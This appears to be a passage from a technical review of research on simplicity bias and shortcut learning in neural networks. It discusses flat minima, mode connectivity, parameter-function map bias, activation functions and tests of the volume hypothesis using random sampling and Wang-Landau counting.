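Flat solutions aren't always better, even when flatness is measured in a way that allows for rescaling. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, compared ordinary image classifiers with ones trained using common methods for improving generalisation, including sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an optimiser designed to find flat minima. The networks trained with these methods often ended up in sharper minima and still did better on new images. In simpler tasks with two classes, a tighter boundary between the classes could make the solution sharper even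 when the network classified new examples perfectly.

Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned. If so, an orientation solution could be sharper than a colour solution because orientation is a more complex cue. The difference in sharpness would then not show that the network learned colour because the colour solution was flatter.

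It is also unclear how generally SGD seeks flat solutions. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) analyses a simple model whose solutions can be arbitrarily sharp. SGD reliably ends at one level of sharpness, which is the lowest available if the label uncertainty is the same in every direction.

*Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization* (2024) reports that SAM reduces simplicity bias by making networks learn different features at more similar speeds. If networks favoured simple cues because those solutions are flatter, an optimiser that seeks flat minima should increase that bias. This would be stronger evidence against the flatness explanation if SAM reliably found flatter minima, but the results of Mason-Williams and colleagues cast doubt on whether it does.

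Local entropy, the number of low-loss solutions near a given one, may be a better local measure. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) presents it as an alternative to curvature. It is closer to volume but, like flatness, covers only one solution at a time.

### Straight and curved paths between cues

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) asked whether networks that rely on different cues can be connected by simple paths of low loss.

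They model each image as coming from independent attributes, such as an object's shape and its background. An intervention changes one attribute and leaves the others alone. A network is invariant to an intervention if the change doesn't increase its loss, and two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same interventions. A colour network and a shape network are therefore dissimilar, even if both have zero loss on the diagonal dataset. Two solutions are mode connected if the loss along some path between them never rises above a linear interpolation of the losses at its ends. They are mechanistically connected if the path also meets this condition on the altered images.

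Lubana and colleagues added artificial cues to three sets of images:

- In CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, they placed a box of 3 × 3 pixels in a position that depended on the label.
- In CIFAR-100, which has a hundred, the colour of the box gave the first digit of the label and its position gave the second.
- In Dominoes, they joined each CIFAR-10 photograph to a picture of an item of clothing from the matching class of another dataset, Fashion-MNIST.

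They could then remove the cue, randomise it, or keep it and change the photograph.

Lubana and colleagues trained two kinds of convolutional network, ResNet-18 and VGG-13, with and without shortcut cues. Only the networks trained with a cue relied on it. Quadratic paths without a loss barrier connected the two kinds of solution, but every straight path they tested had a barrier. This remained true after they reordered the hidden units, which changes a network's position in parameter space but not its function. The quadratic paths depended on the data used to find them, and performance along them did not stay high on images with altered cues.

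Curved paths are unsurprising. Lubana and colleagues use earlier theorems to show that a continuous low-loss path connects any two solutions in a sufficiently large network, whatever cues the solutions use. Under certain assumptions about the network, it is large enough if each layer has one more unit than the task requires. The low-loss region is then connected, with colour solutions in one part and orientation solutions in another. Finding a path between the two parts therefore does not show how large either one is.

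Straight paths might be more informative. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no straight low-loss path connects two solutions, even after accounting for symmetries such as the order of the units, the networks are mechanistically dissimilar. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, still describes this as a conjecture.

Lubana and colleagues prove the converse for networks with one hidden layer. If two such networks rely on cues of different complexity, no reordering of their units will create a straight low-loss path between them. A straight path requires both networks to activate the same hidden units for each input, and a cue with several bands needs a different activation pattern from one that takes a single cut. When the cues differ but are equally complex, a straight path may exist. In a purely linear model, for example, a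 straight low-loss path connects any two solutions.

Failing to find a straight path is weak evidence that two networks use different cues. According to *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025), straight paths between complex networks usually require a shared origin, such as an earlier stage of the same training run. Two networks that start from different random weights may use the same cue and still have no obvious straight path between them. The right reordering of units might reveal one, but finding the best reordering is so hard that Lubana and colleagues had to use an approximate method.

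A straight, low-loss path between two networks also doesn't show that they behave alike. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* describes groups of networks that branched from the same partly trained network. Even blends of several networks in a group had low loss. But when the networks did not fit the training data perfectly, the share of examples that all of them got right was well below their average accuracy.

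Lubana and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning (further training on new data) makes a network stop relying on a cue. They trained ResNet-18 on 47,500 CIFAR-10 images, some of which contained the box, and then fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without boxes. The table shows accuracy on test images when 60 percent of the original training images contained the box. A network that ignored the box would score about the same in the first three columns and about 10 percent (chance) in the last.

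| Method | No box | Correct box | Box in random position | Correct box, random photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium steps | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Fine-tuning, small steps | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Retraining the last layer only | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.75% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network did fairly well on images without a box, but it still usually followed the box when the box and the photograph conflicted. A test using only images without a box would not have revealed this.

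Lubana and colleagues' method, shown in the last row, adds two terms to the loss. One encourages a barrier on the straight line between the new weights and the original ones. The other makes the network's internal representations of images with and without the cue more alike. Without the barrier term, the network scored 93 percent with the correct box and 75.8 percent with no box, so much of the method's effect came from that term. The method was less successful on CIFAR-100. When 90 percent of the training images had contained the box, the network scored 72.9 percent with the correct box and only 28.5 percent without it.

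Ordinary fine-tuning did change the cue in two cases. The first was when the steps were large, though training this way on the small clean dataset often led to poor accuracy. The second was when the box had predicted the label perfectly in the original training data, so the network had learned nothing useful from the photographs and had to start learning from them to fit the new data. In both cases, the straight low-loss path to the original network disappeared. When the box had predicted the label imperfectly and the steps were small or medium, the path remained and the network still relied on the box.

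This persistence makes sense because the loss on clean images, which contain no box, doesn't depend on how the network would respond to one. Similarly, the diagonal dataset doesn't constrain the network's response to the off-diagonal cells. A network that has already learned something about the photographs can fit the clean images by improving on that, without changing how it responds to a box.

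## Why simple cues should fill more of parameter space

Scimeca and colleagues explain the preference for colour with an argument about random weights. They take it from earlier work on why neural networks do well on new data. It has five steps:

1. Many different weight settings compute the same function.
2. The more complex a function is, the lower the upper limit on the chance that random weights compute it.
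3. A cue is as complex as the simplest function that reproduces its labels.
4. Solutions that use simple cues should therefore fill more of parameter space than solutions that use complex ones.
5. Training should therefore be more likely to find them.

Step 1 is true of any network whose layers can be rescaled without changing its outputs. The remaining steps need evidence, and step 4 doesn't strictly follow from the steps before it.

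### The probability bound

Step 2 comes from Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*. They took a bound that already worked for other systems, such as the folding of RNA, and applied it to neural networks. If P(f) is the probability that randomly drawn weights compute the function f, then

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

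Here K(f) is an estimate of f's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. If a = 1, ten extra bits of complexity lower the limit on P(f) by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, and a hundred extra bits lower it by a factor of about 10^30. P(f) is also the solution volume of f, because it is the share of parameter space that computes f, weighted by the distribution of the random weights.

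The bound holds because a likely function always has a short description. Anyone who knows a network's architecture and the distribution of its weights could, in principle, work out the probability of every function and give the most likely functions the shortest code words. A function with probability P(f) then needs a code word of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits, so a function that comes up once in a thousand draws needs about ten bits. A program containing the code word, the architecture and the distribution can reproduce f, so K(f) is at most log₂(1/P(f)) + c, where c is the length of the rest of the program. Rearranging gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c). The bound includes the constants a and b because researchers can only estimate K(f).

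This is useful only if c is small compared with the complexity of typical functions, as it is for ordinary architectures. A typical function of n yes-or-no inputs takes about 2^n bits to describe, one for each combination of inputs, while the description of the network grows much more slowly with n.

The bound implies that any function much more likely than average must be simple. It does not prove that such functions exist, because it would also hold if every function were equally likely. Researchers have to sample real networks to find out whether they are biased towards simple functions.

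If there are, the consequences for the diagonal dataset are easy to work out. The colour rule and the orientation rule both fit every training image. Suppose we draw random weights and keep only those that fit the training data. This divides the probability of each rule by the same number, the total probability of a fit, so

P(colour | fits the data) / P(orientation | fits the data) = P(colour) / P(orientation)

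The training data cancel out. Any preference for colour under random sampling was already there before the network saw an image.

### Sampling random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues looked for such a bias in a very small network. It had seven inputs and one output, each either 0 or 1, and two hidden layers of 40 units. Each hidden unit summed its inputs and applied an activation function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions from inputs to output.

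They drew 10^8 random weight settings and counted how often each function came up. Some functions came up many orders of magnitude more often than others. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice would be less than one in 10^22.

To estimate a function's complexity, they wrote its 128 outputs in a row and compressed them with the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, which saves space by reusing chunks that appeared earlier. Every function that came up often had low complexity. The pattern was similar with other complexity measures, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, and with other weight distributions.

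They fitted a curve to the frequencies and estimated that the probabilities of all the functions span 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, because with their largest sample, of 10^10 weight settings, they could measure only about ten orders of magnitude directly.

In larger networks, random weight settings almost never produce the same function twice, so counting can't show how probable each function is. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew 250 random weight settings for a four-layer convolutional network, recorded how each one labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and approximated the probability of each labelling with a formula for infinitely wide networks. The more probable labellings were again simpler, in that fewer photographs had a nearby input with a different label.

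De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, proved a related result for very wide ReLU networks that sort strings of n bits into two classes. For a classifier chosen uniformly from all possible ones, the nearest string in the other class is typically one bit flip away. For a random network, the average distance to the nearest such string is at least √(n / (2π ln n)), or about 13 flips when n = 10,000. When bits are flipped at random, a uniformly chosen classifier changes its answer after two flips on average, while random networks took about n/3 flips in simulations.

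Flipping one bit changes the network's output by an amount of order 1/√n, so a few flips rarely change the output's sign. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, but simulations of finite networks agreed with it closely.

### Simple functions that are rare

The same theorem shows where the argument from simplicity can fail. The parity function returns 1 if a string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. A one-line program can compute it, but flipping any bit changes its answer. As De Palma and colleagues point out, the probability that a random network computes parity therefore shrinks exponentially as the strings get longer.

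Parity is consistent with the bound, which is only an upper limit. The bound implies that any function random networks compute often is simple, but it allows some simple functions to be rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) reports simple but rare outputs in several systems, including a perceptron (a network with no hidden layer) with seven inputs. The outputs furthest below the bound came from unusually simple inputs. In a neural network, the inputs to the map are the weights, so such a function would need weights with a regular pattern, which random sampling seldom produces.

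*Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) describes having many simple but improbable outputs as a signature of simplicity bias. These outputs together account for little of the total probability, so a function drawn at random usually lies fairly close to the bound. But experimenters chose colour and orientation rather than drawing them at random, so either could be an exception.

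If orientation is complex, the bound therefore limits how common orientation solutions can be, but it can't guarantee that colour solutions are common, however simple colour is. Evidence that they are common has to come from the networks themselves. Hermann and Lampinen's decoding results from untrained networks provide some indirect evidence.

De Palma and colleagues' theorem also suggests that a cue's sensitivity to small changes in the input may matter more than the length of the program that computes it. Altering a few pixels of a red square leaves it mostly red, but a slight rotation can change a symbol's orientation class. On this view, orientation solutions are rare partly because of how experimenters divide orientation into classes.

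### Outnumbered by complex functions

Random weights can be far more likely to produce a particular simple function than any particular complex one, yet still almost never produce that simple function, because there are so many complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and random weights are about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity. If the bias is slightly weaker and the probability falls as 2^(−0.9K), a function with 100 more bits of complexity is 2^90 times less likely, but there are 2^100 times as many such functions. Together, they are 1,024 times as likely as all the functions at the lower level of complexity.

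Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested what happens when the bias weakens. Earlier researchers had found it difficult to test what the bias does because, in ReLU networks, it hardly changes with the spread of the random weights. Mingard, Rees and colleagues used the same seven-input task but a network with ten hidden layers and a different activation function, tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. In such a network, increasing the spread of the weights leads to a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer.

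With a spread of 1, the tanh network produced all levels of complexity about equally often. With a spread of 8, it mostly produced complex functions. Mingard and colleagues estimated that the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But the average function has a probability of about 3 × 10^(−39), so each of the simplest functions would come up only about three times in 10^14 draws.

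Mingard and colleagues then trained both versions from 1,000 random starting points on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, the chaotic network made many more errors than the other network and usually learned a function more complex than the target. The other network usually learned one simpler than the target. Both did badly on very complex targets. Fully connected tanh networks trained on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs also made more errors on new images when their initial weights had a larger spread or they had more layers.

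This is better evidence than a correlation between probability and complexity, because Mingard and colleagues changed the strength of the bias and observed the effect on training. However, larger initial weights also change the course of gradient descent, so the weaker bias may not be the only cause. But they also predicted the complexity of the learned functions using only the random network's bias and how well functions of each complexity fitted the data. These predictions used no information about gradient descent, yet they matched the main trends in the trained networks.

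These experiments did not involve competing cues, but they suggest that for a chaotic network on the nine-cell grid, the pure colour rule could be much likelier than any particular irregular labelling, yet less likely than all the irregular labellings combined. Such a network would often follow no single cue. For a network to use colour consistently, colour solutions must therefore be more common than all other ways of fitting the training data combined, not just more common than orientation solutions.

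### The role of activation functions

The contrast between ReLU and tanh suggests that the bias comes from particular design choices. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) examined many such choices in untrained networks. They gave random weights to networks with two inputs and computed the output at every point of a 64 × 64 grid. This turns each function into a greyscale picture, which is smooth if the function is simple and busy if it is complex. They measured complexity by the frequencies in the picture, the order of the polynomials needed to approximate it, and how well it compressed. The three measures agreed closely.

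Random ReLU networks almost always computed simple functions, whatever their depth and the size of their weights. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activation functions, complexity rose sharply as the networks became deeper or their weights larger. Other components also had an effect:

- Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low.
- Layer normalisation, which rescales the activity in each layer to a standard size, removed the effect of weight size.
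- Multiplying internal signals together raised complexity.
- Adding more units to each layer made no difference.

Teney and colleagues built a network out of sine waves that had no preference for any frequency. With random weights its output looked like white noise, and after training it was practically useless. Simplicity bias is therefore a property of the kinds of network that researchers have found to work well, not of neural networks in general.

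Teney and colleagues also tested how a network's preferred complexity affects which cue it learns. They joined each MNIST digit to a uniform band of grey. The target output was proportional to both the digit's value and the band's brightness, except in the 3 percent of training images that had a random band. To change the network's preferred complexity, they multiplied the input to each activation function by a constant. Tanh, Gaussian and sine networks relied on the band when the constant was small and became better at using the digit when it was medium. They got worse at using the digit again when the constant was large, as one would expect if they then favoured functions more complex than digit recognition.

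This is some of the clearest evidence that a network's bias before training affects which cue it uses afterwards. But the constant may also change how quickly gradient descent learns each cue, so the result doesn't show that abundance in parameter space is the mechanism.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, used an optimisation procedure to design the activation function. The procedure represents the function as about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trains a network with the function held fixed, and an outer loop adjusts the points to improve the network's results on data outside its training set.

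For image classification, the procedure found little improvement over ReLU. When it started from ReLU, it arrived at a smooth version that closely resembles GeLU, another common activation function. In other tasks, the learned activation functions improved results by making the network compute more complex functions. These tasks included predicting a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, classifying rows of tables, and modular arithmetic, where a network learned addition about ten times as fast as with ReLU. A bias towards simple functions therefore helps with some problems and hurts with others.

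To study shortcut learning, they used images that combined digits and photographs, like those of Shah and colleagues. A fully connected network with ReLU again relied entirely on the digits. They then trained one activation function to favour digits and another to favour photographs. Each shifted the network towards the cue it was trained to favour, with no change to the optimiser.

But the network with the photograph-favouring function never did as well on photographs as one trained without the competing digits, and with long enough training it went back to relying mainly on the digits. The activation function evidently affects which cue a network uses at a given stage of training, but does not fully determine which cue it ends up using.

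Teney and colleagues attribute such effects to abundance. In a separate experiment on tabular data, they varied the weights of trained networks along two random directions and found that the functions around networks with learned activation functions were more complex than those around ReLU networks. They infer that complex functions are more abundant in the parameter space of networks with learned activations. The result supports the abundance account but has the same weakness as the two-dimensional pictures of the loss around colour and orientation solutions.

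### How complex is each cue?

Step 3 of the argument applies the idea of complexity to cues. Scimeca and colleagues define the complexity of a cue as

K(cue) = min K(f), over all functions f whose loss on the cue's labels is below δ

where δ is a small number. In other words, it is the length of the shortest program that reproduces the labels almost perfectly. As a stand-in, they replaced the program with a network and its length with the number of parameters. They trained ResNet20s of different widths to label DSprites images by a given cue and recorded the smallest one that made errors on less than 1 percent of its training data.

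The table compares the results with the order in which networks prefer the cues and with the order of the cues' basins of attraction. Scimeca and colleagues measured these basins by disturbing a solution and retraining it.

| Cue | Parameters in smallest successful network | Rank by preference | Rank by basin size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
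| Orientation | more than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

Complexity and preference rank the four cues in the same order. Four cues can be ordered in 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings would match exactly about 4 percent of the time. The match is encouraging but not conclusive, especially because the estimates cover only one set of images.

The ranking of cues by basin size does not quite match the rankings by complexity and by network preference. Shape has a larger basin than scale, although shape is more complex and networks prefer it less. If networks prefer simple cues because their solutions are abundant, as the argument claims, a measure of abundance should agree with both of the other rankings. Either basin size is a poor measure of abundance, or complexity affects preference in some other way, such as by making a cue slower to learn. We can't tell which from the rankings alone.

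The parameter counts are also approximate. Doubling the width of a convolutional network roughly quadruples its parameters, and the count rises by a factor of about 3.8 from colour to scale and again from scale to shape. This suggests that Scimeca and colleagues doubled the width at each step. If so, the smallest network that can learn shape might have between about 4,600 and 17,600 parameters, and colour might need fewer than 1,200. A finer search would probably not change the order of the cues, but it might change the ratios between their counts.

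The counts cannot be converted into odds either. If each parameter counted as one bit and a were 1, the limit on the probability of the colour rule would be about 10^1,000 times the limit for scale. A network that sampled solutions by volume would then be very unlikely to use scale when colour was available, yet ResNet20's answers on the diagonal dataset partly reflected scale. One parameter clearly does not equal one bit here, and Scimeca and colleagues do not estimate how many bits it does equal.

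A more basic problem is that the method measures what gradient descent can find. Every network failed to memorise the orientation labels, but some setting of their weights might still do so. A cue that is hard to learn will seem complex even if its shortest program is short. If networks prefer cues that are easy to learn, as the speed account proposes, the size of the smallest successful network would predict their preferences even if abundance had no effect.

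The estimates are also specific to one architecture. In theory, changing the programming language alters Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, but that constant can be larger than the differences between cues. For example, an object's location is a simple cue for a fully connected network but not for a convolutional one. Measuring complexity with ResNet20 makes sense for predicting which cues ResNet20 will prefer, but is less useful for explaining why very different architectures all prefer colour.

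Small networks may still be a practical way to find shortcuts. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* uses a low-capacity network to detect whether a dataset contains a shortcut. The reasoning is that a hard problem is unlikely to have a trivial solution, so if a very small network does well on one, it has probably found a superficial cue. This method requires only that small networks learn shortcut cues more easily than core cues, whatever the reason.

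*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) argues that the large volume of solutions that do well on new data is a consequence of simplicity bias, not a separate explanation. The probability of each function depends only on the network and the distribution of its weights, not on the test data that determine which functions do well. By the same reasoning, solutions that use colour have the same volume whether the designer regards colour as a shortcut or as the core cue.

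Step 5 applies the volume hypothesis to cues. Valle Pérez and colleagues explicitly assume that SGD samples solutions roughly in proportion to their volume, and say that this question needs much more work.

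## Estimates of solution volume without gradient training

Researchers have used two methods to test whether SGD samples solutions roughly in proportion to their volume. Some replace gradient descent with random sampling and check whether the resulting networks behave differently. Others measure the low-loss region around networks that gradient descent has already found. The results conflict, partly because "volume hypothesis" can mean several things.

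### Versions of the volume hypothesis

In its strongest form, the hypothesis is that training is an exact Bayesian sampler. The probability density of ending at the weights θ would be proportional to

ρ(θ) × exp(−L(θ))

where ρ is the density of the initialisation distribution and L is the loss. Two kinds of solution with the same loss could then differ in probability only because one fills more of parameter space. Scherlis and Belrose think this version is probably false for real networks.

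For example, suppose the loss is a bowl that curves four times as steeply in one direction as in the other, and training starts from a round cloud of points. Sampling by the formula, with a flat ρ, would give a cloud twice as wide in the shallow direction as in the steep one. Gradient descent instead shrinks the cloud faster in the steep direction, so the ratio of the widths grows exponentially without limit. Adding the same amount of random noise in every direction would correct this, but only after unrealistically long training. SGD's noise comes from its random batches and is uneven, so training need not settle into this kind of equilibrium, as *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* points out.

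A weaker version of the claim allows training to favour some points within a low-loss region, but holds that the chance of ending in that region is proportional to the volume of the whole neighbourhood containing it. If the neighbourhood is the catchment, meaning all the starting points from which training reaches the region, this is almost true by definition. The claim is substantive only if the neighbourhood is the low-loss region itself. In large networks, low-loss regions may also be connected, leaving no separate regions to compare unless one divides them by what the networks do.

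Scherlis and Belrose offer a third version that makes this division and suits cues well. For colour and shape solutions, it starts from the identity

P(colour) / P(shape) = [V(colour) / V(shape)] × [D(colour) / D(shape)]

Here P is the probability that training ends at a solution of that kind, and V is its solution volume. D is the average factor by which training has raised the probability density in that part of parameter space, so it is 1 everywhere before training. The identity holds whether or not the hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is that, even at the end of training, the volume ratio matters more than the density ratio on a logarithmic scale. If training produced 10,000 colour networks for every shape network, and colour solutions filled 1,000 times the volume, training would have contributed only the remaining factor of ten.

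Most experiments have tested a claim about generalisation instead. Pakman and colleagues define the volume hypothesis as the claim that, among weights with zero training error, those that do well on new data fill a large volume. They note that Scherlis and Belrose define it differently, by the volume of regions with low training loss, as do Fan and colleagues.

### Replacing gradient descent with random guesses

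Valle Pérez and colleagues made an early comparison of SGD with random sampling, using functions with yes-or-no inputs. Two variants of SGD found individual functions about as often as random sampling would have, as estimated with an approximation for very wide networks. The researchers also discussed possible signs that SGD sometimes departs from random sampling.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, extended the comparison to images, film reviews and radar data. They identified a function by the labels it gives to a fixed set of test inputs. In a typical experiment, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks on the same two-class task, each from new random weights, and counted how often each labelling appeared. They then estimated how often the same labellings would appear among randomly drawn weights that fit the training data.

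The two sets of probabilities agreed well for several architectures and for five training algorithms, including SGD and Adam. The estimated volumes of different labellings spanned hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training nearly always found labellings from the tiny fraction with the largest volumes. How often training finds a labelling measures the size of its catchment, or basin of attraction, so labellings with larger volumes had larger catchments in these experiments.

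But a good correlation over such a wide range can hide errors large enough to matter for cues. If training favoured colour a thousand times more than expected from its volume, the point would hardly stand out on a plot covering hundreds of orders of magnitude. The volume estimates also come from a formula that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

A more direct method is to draw weights uniformly at random until a network labels every training example correctly. Chiang, Ni and colleagues did this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, using an algorithm called guess-and-check. With few training examples, the resulting networks were about as accurate on new data as networks trained with SGD, and so were networks trained with another gradient-free method. Chiang and colleagues concluded that generalisation does not depend strongly on the choice of optimiser.

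Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to how Chiang and colleagues had initialised SGD. They repeated the comparison with 2,000 small convolutional networks per method, each fitted to 16 MNIST images of zeros and sevens. Guess-and-check networks averaged 82.8 percent accuracy on new images. Networks trained with SGD averaged 83.6 percent from Chiang and colleagues' initialisation but 96.3 percent from a standard one.

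Chiang and colleagues drew every starting weight from between −1 and 1, which is large for such a network. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is tiny once the network gets every training label right. The gradients then almost vanish, and SGD stops making progress while the boundary between the classes is still close to the training images. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess-and-check, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive constant changes the size of a ReLU network's outputs but not which class it predicts.

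Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. Although these networks already fitted the training images, further training improved nearly all of them on new images, making them about as good as networks that SGD had trained from ordinary starting weights. SGD was therefore moving away from the typical solution towards a rarer, better one. Volume still explains some of the accuracy, since 82.8 percent is far above the 50 percent expected by chance, but it doesn't explain the difference between 82.8 and 96.3 percent.

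Varying network size helps to separate the influence of SGD from that of the architecture. When Peleg and Hein made networks wider, SGD's accuracy improved while guess-and-check's stayed about the same, as did the share of random networks that fitted the data. They attribute the benefit of width to SGD. When they added layers, guess-and-check got worse and SGD either got worse or stayed level, which suggests that the architecture is responsible for the decline. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, and their training sets had at most 32 images for MNIST and 24 for CIFAR-10. In matrix factorisation, a much simpler model, guess-and-check instead provably generalises better as the model gets deeper, and worse as it gets wider.

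The training sets were small because guess-and-check quickly becomes impractical as the number of images grows. A classifier that chose between two labels by coin flip would fit 32 images about once in 4.3 billion tries. With ten classes, fitting 30 images would take about 10^30 tries.

### Counting solutions with Wang-Landau sampling

Pakman and colleagues got around this limit with the Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a system at each energy, including very rare ones. They applied it to convolutional networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. The smallest network, which they used as the base model, had 75,958 weights and therefore about 10^22,866 possible settings. They wanted to estimate g(A, Q), the number of settings that classify A training images correctly and have test accuracy Q.

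The algorithm takes a random walk through the possible settings:

1. Start with the same guess for every g(A, Q) and a correction factor f of about 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, typically three to nine, and compute the new training and test accuracies.
3. Accept the change with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if this ratio is above 1.
4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair of accuracies by f, whether or not the change was accepted.
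5. Once the walk has visited all the pairs about equally often, replace f with its square root and repeat from step 2 until f is almost exactly 1.

A walk that accepted every change would spend nearly all its time at the most common accuracies. Step 3 counteracts this by making the walk less likely to enter a pair of accuracies with a high current estimate of g, and step 4 raises a pair's estimate each time the walk visits it. Visits become evenly spread across the pairs only when the estimates of g are proportional to the true counts. Pakman and colleagues ran four or six walks at once over overlapping ranges of accuracy and allowed swaps of settings between them. The longest run took 645 hours.

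They estimated how well random sampling would do by finding the most common test accuracy among weight settings that classified every training image correctly. The number of such settings fell so steeply on either side of this accuracy that a random solution would almost certainly score close to it. They then trained networks of the same design with a form of gradient descent adapted to two-valued weights. The table gives the test accuracies on MNIST. The deeper model has an extra convolutional layer, and the wider one has twice as many hidden units.

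| Training images | Base, random | Base, gradient | Deeper, random | Deeper, gradient | Wider, random | Wider, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 29.5% | 55.2% | 30.9% | 59.5% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 70.5% | 78.8% | 68.7% | 84.1% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 72.9% | 85.5% | 77.1% | 89.0% |

For the base model, the advantage of gradient descent fell from 30.2 percentage points with 30 images to 13.5 with 600. The pattern was similar for most other combinations of model and dataset, including on Fashion-MNIST. One exception was the deeper model on MNIST, where the advantage grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images, though the model's scores under gradient descent varied by several points. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows.

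This conclusion partly depends on measuring the gap in percentage points, because that gap tends to shrink as both methods approach 100 percent. On MNIST, the ratio of their error rates rose with more data. With 30 images, the base model made 1.7 times as many errors under random sampling as under gradient descent, and with 600 images it made 2.2 times as many. The ratio also rose for the deeper and wider models, but on Fashion-MNIST it fell for all three. Random solutions clearly improve with more data, but the MNIST results don't show them catching up with gradient descent by both measures.

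Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, had reached a result much more favourable to volume. They used methods from molecular simulation to estimate entropy, the logarithm of volume, at each combination of training loss and test performance. In four tasks, the test performance with the highest entropy at low training loss generally matched or exceeded SGD's. The published version (2026) adds that this advantage is larger in narrower networks. In one task, it faded at a width of 1,000 units.

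Pakman and colleagues suggest that data size explains why this result differs from Peleg and Hein's. That can't be the whole explanation, because Yang and colleagues' MNIST experiment used only 250 training images, while Pakman and colleagues used 300 and still found random sampling 16.6 points behind for the base model. A more obvious difference is network size. Yang and colleagues' MNIST network had 362 parameters, compared with about 76,000 in the other experiment, so its training images may have left much less room for poor solutions. This would fit their finding about narrow networks, but nobody appears to have varied both network size and data size in one such experiment.

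Solutions that outperform those found by SGD support the claim that large regions generalise well. But they also count against the idea that volume decides what training finds, because they mean that SGD did not end at a typical solution. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) describes a similar difference on modular arithmetic. High-entropy networks kept about 95 percent accuracy on the original task after memorising new, noisy data, while networks trained with the optimiser AdamW dropped to about 75 percent. If AdamW had sampled solutions by volume, the two groups should have behaved alike.

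### The volume around a single network

Counting methods estimate the total volume of all solutions of a given kind, but they don't scale to large networks. Scherlis and Belrose instead estimate the local volume around one trained network, which they call the anchor. A weight setting belongs to this neighbourhood if the network's predicted probabilities stay close to the anchor's all along the straight line from the anchor to that setting. Predictions count as close if their Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, is below a small cutoff, usually 0.01.

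To measure the neighbourhood, they choose a random direction from the anchor and search for the distance r at which the behaviour crosses the cutoff. They repeat this for many directions. In a network with n parameters, the ordinary volume is

volume = (volume of the n-dimensional unit ball) × (average of rⁿ over all directions)

They then weight each point by the initialisation distribution, so that the result is a probability.

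The formula is exact, but estimates from a limited number of directions come out far too small. Because r is raised to the power n, the longest directions dominate the result, and random sampling almost never finds them. Suppose a neighbourhood in 1,000 dimensions is an ellipsoid that extends 1 unit along half of its axes and 10 units along the other half. A random direction mixes all the axes, and the short ones limit how far it can go, so r is nearly always about 1.4. But the ellipsoid has the same volume as a ball of radius 3.2, the geometric mean of its axes. Because the ratio of these two radii is raised to the power 1,000, the typical estimate is too small by a factor of about 10^350. Sampling a million directions instead of a hundred would barely help.

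Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem with a preconditioner, a matrix that stretches the random directions so that they point more often along flat parts of the landscape. They then divide out the stretching, so the average remains correct in principle. If the neighbourhood were an ellipsoid, the ideal preconditioner would give the exact volume from a single direction. For large networks, they build the preconditioner from the running averages of squared gradients that Adam already stores, since large gradients tend to indicate steep directions.

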